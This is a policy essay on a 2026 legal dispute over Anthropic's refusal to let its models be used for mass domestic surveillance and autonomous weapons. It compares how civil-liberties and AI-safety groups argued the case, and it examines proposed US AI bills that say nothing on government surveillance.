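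Researchers at competing AI companies made an argument closer to the safety camp's. Dozens of scientists at OpenAI and Google signed a brief in their personal capacities, arguing that, without public law, developers' own limits on AI are a "vital safeguard" against its "catastrophic misuse" (quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre). Nearly 900 employees of the two companies also signed an open letter. According to Fortune (2026), the letter urged their employers to refuse government requests to use AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous killing. Signing such a letter carries some risk for employees.

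Protect Democracy, an organisation that opposes authoritarianism in the United States, filed the brief for the scientists, as it explains in *Safeguarding frontier AI labs' guardrails from government overreach* (2026). This is the clearest case of direct cooperation in the dispute, because a democracy group's lawyers helped AI researchers explain the technology's dangers, and the researchers contributed their expertise to a case about limits on the state.

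Protect Democracy also joined more than 30 former defence officials and technology policy leaders in asking Congress to investigate. The signatories included the head of the CDT and Michael Hayden, who ran the National Security Agency when it began wiretapping without warrants after the September 2001 attacks. The ACLU and the CDT cite that programme as an example of what goes wrong when the government decides for itself what is lawful. Hayden and the CDT could agree that the Pentagon had misused its powers against a company without agreeing about surveillance.

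The Clearinghouse's record of the Washington case lists briefs from many other supporters, including 149 former judges, Catholic theologians, investors and technology trade associations. It lists none from the Center for AI Safety or the Future of Life Institute, another prominent safety group. The Future of Life Institute did publish a statement by its founder, Max Tegmark, the day after Anthropic's refusal. *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War's ultimatum* (2026) calls autonomous weapons and AI surveillance "affronts to our dignity and liberty" and urges lawmakers to turn the two limits into law.

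The dispute therefore shows a real but narrow shared aim. Groups with very different reasons agreed that the government should not punish a company for refusing to help with mass surveillance. Some of them also agreed that Congress should set the limits. The EFF doesn't want people's privacy to depend on "closed-door contract negotiations", and the ACLU and the CDT consider existing law far too weak. This could lead to a joint campaign for a statute, but the groups would have to agree on the text of a ban, which is much harder than opposing a punishment.

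Their priorities still differed. The ACLU and the CDT called autonomous weapons important but outside the scope of their brief. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) treats the dispute mainly as a warning about weapons. The rights camp was divided over which of Anthropic's limits deserved the most attention, and the safety camp's best-known organisations left most of the court work on surveillance to others.

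### Americans only

Anthropic's limit concerned the mass surveillance of Americans, who make up about 4 per cent of the world's population. Four organisations, including Access Now and the Center for Constitutional Rights, thought the company's limits too weak and filed a brief in California that supported neither side. The brief is mainly about the danger to civilians when the military uses AI to help choose targets, as the organisations say it was doing with Claude in its bombing campaign in Iran. In the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Human Rights & Tech Justice Organizations Urge Court to Take into Account* (2026), one of their lawyers objects that the limits would permit mass surveillance of non-citizens living in the United States, and says such "meager restrictions" should not set the standard for AI safety.

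The point about non-citizens is strong because American agencies have concentrated their new surveillance tools on immigrants and foreign visitors. A company could fully honour the limit while its model searched the social media accounts of every foreign student in the country.

Even for Americans, the limit depends on what "mass surveillance" means. The ACLU and the CDT cite reports that Anthropic had not objected to the use of Claude on information gathered under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. That information may include data from a programme that has nearly 300,000 foreign targets and collects hundreds of millions of communications a year. Many of these are between a target and an American, and analysts can search for the Americans' communications without a warrant. The two organisations say this raises important questions about where Anthropic has set its limit, though they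 still support its right to set one.

Anthropic's supporters use different terms for the people they want to protect. In their brief, the ACLU and the CDT use "Americans" to mean everyone in the United States, plus citizens and permanent residents abroad. The EFF uses "U.S. persons", a legal term that generally excludes temporary visitors. Using one phrase for different groups of people is one sign of relabelling.

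Anthropic's limit is easier to defend with the lock-in argument than with the rights argument. Americans are the people best placed to vote out, strike against or disobey an American ruler, so a rule that keeps the state from watching them protects most of the opposition such a ruler would have to fear. The protection is incomplete, because an allied government could watch Americans on Washington's behalf, and the United States could help a friendly dictator watch his own subjects. Someone who worries mainly about lock-in might still regard the limit as most of a ban, but if surveillance violates a human right, the limit leaves nearly all of humanity unprotected.

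### What the 2026 safety proposals leave out

If both camps want a law against mass surveillance, it could go in one of the major proposals on advanced AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares three proposals before the US Congress, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

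| Document from 2026 | Status | Main provisions | Whom they restrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Evaluations and power to block dangerous models, without binding federal safety standards | AI developers |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed | Government approval before the release of an advanced model | AI developers |
| SAFE AI Act | Draft | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability for some of the harm models do | AI developers |
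| White House Accord | Voluntary | Internal safety teams and outside auditors | AI developers |
| Paris Call | Voluntary | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents | Mainly AI developers |

Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) describes the commitments under the White House Accord, and The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) describes those in the Paris Call. None of the main provisions in the table limits a government's use of AI to watch people.

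This is evidence about priorities, because politicians have limited time and these are the measures they chose to write first. It is weaker evidence about aims, because Congress usually deals with surveillance in separate laws, and a supporter of the MONITOR Act might be just as keen on a privacy bill. Adding surveillance provisions to a safety bill could also lose the votes of members close to the intelligence agencies.

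But the omission could itself do harm. A government that can block a model can put strong pressure on its developer. Suppose a company has spent $5 billion on a model that needs official approval for release. An official might hint that approval would come sooner if the company dropped its limits on surveillance. The Pentagon tried something similar with a supply-chain label, under a law that Congress wrote to keep out spies and saboteurs. The proposed regulator would be in the Commerce Department, and courts could review its decisions, but the judges in the Anthropic cases disagreed about how far the government could go.

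A single clause would reduce this danger by forbidding the regulator to consider a company's refusal to assist with surveillance when judging whether a model is safe. Safety groups would keep a regulator able to stop dangerous models, and rights groups would get some protection for companies that refuse. If safety groups insisted on the clause even when it made their bill harder to pass, they would be giving something up for the other camp's sake.

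### The reasons rights groups give

Rights groups have hardly used the argument about permanent dictatorship in the Anthropic dispute. The EFF argues from free speech and privacy, and the four groups that backed neither side argue from the laws of war and the rights of civilians. In the summary of their brief, the ACLU and the CDT warn that AI surveillance could destroy people's expectations of privacy, limit their freedom of association, make discrimination easier and damage the country's social fabric. Elsewhere they write that mass domestic surveillance could have "catastrophic consequences", but they don't limit that term to permanent harm.

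The two organisations do borrow the second premise of the lock-in argument, that close surveillance stops organised opposition. In a footnote, they cite Amodei's January essay for its warning that AI could "detect pockets of disloyalty forming" and stamp them out before they grew. But they cite it to support a point about profiling and civil liberties, and they don't argue that a government using AI this way could last for ever.

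The catastrophic-risk camp has also borrowed arguments from the rights camp. Tegmark, whose institute is best known for warning about the loss of human control, spoke of dignity and liberty when he condemned surveillance. Anthropic publicly defended its refusal in terms of democratic values and fundamental rights, even though its chief executive had written at length about AI helping governments to seize or keep power. When the two camps make the same arguments in public, those arguments come mostly from the rights camp.

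Courts don't need to estimate the odds of a catastrophe, so a lawyer would gain nothing by bringing up permanent dictatorship if the client could win without it. The Global Call's organisers similarly left out extinction to attract more signatures.

Public statements are an unreliable guide to what people believe. A civil liberties lawyer may privately fear permanent dictatorship, and a safety researcher may use the language of rights only because it persuades judges. Their organizations' budgets would be more informative. If rights groups began to pay for work on how AI might replace soldiers and officials, or safety groups began to fund lawsuits for immigrants under government surveillance, each would be spending money on a problem that its own argument had not put first.
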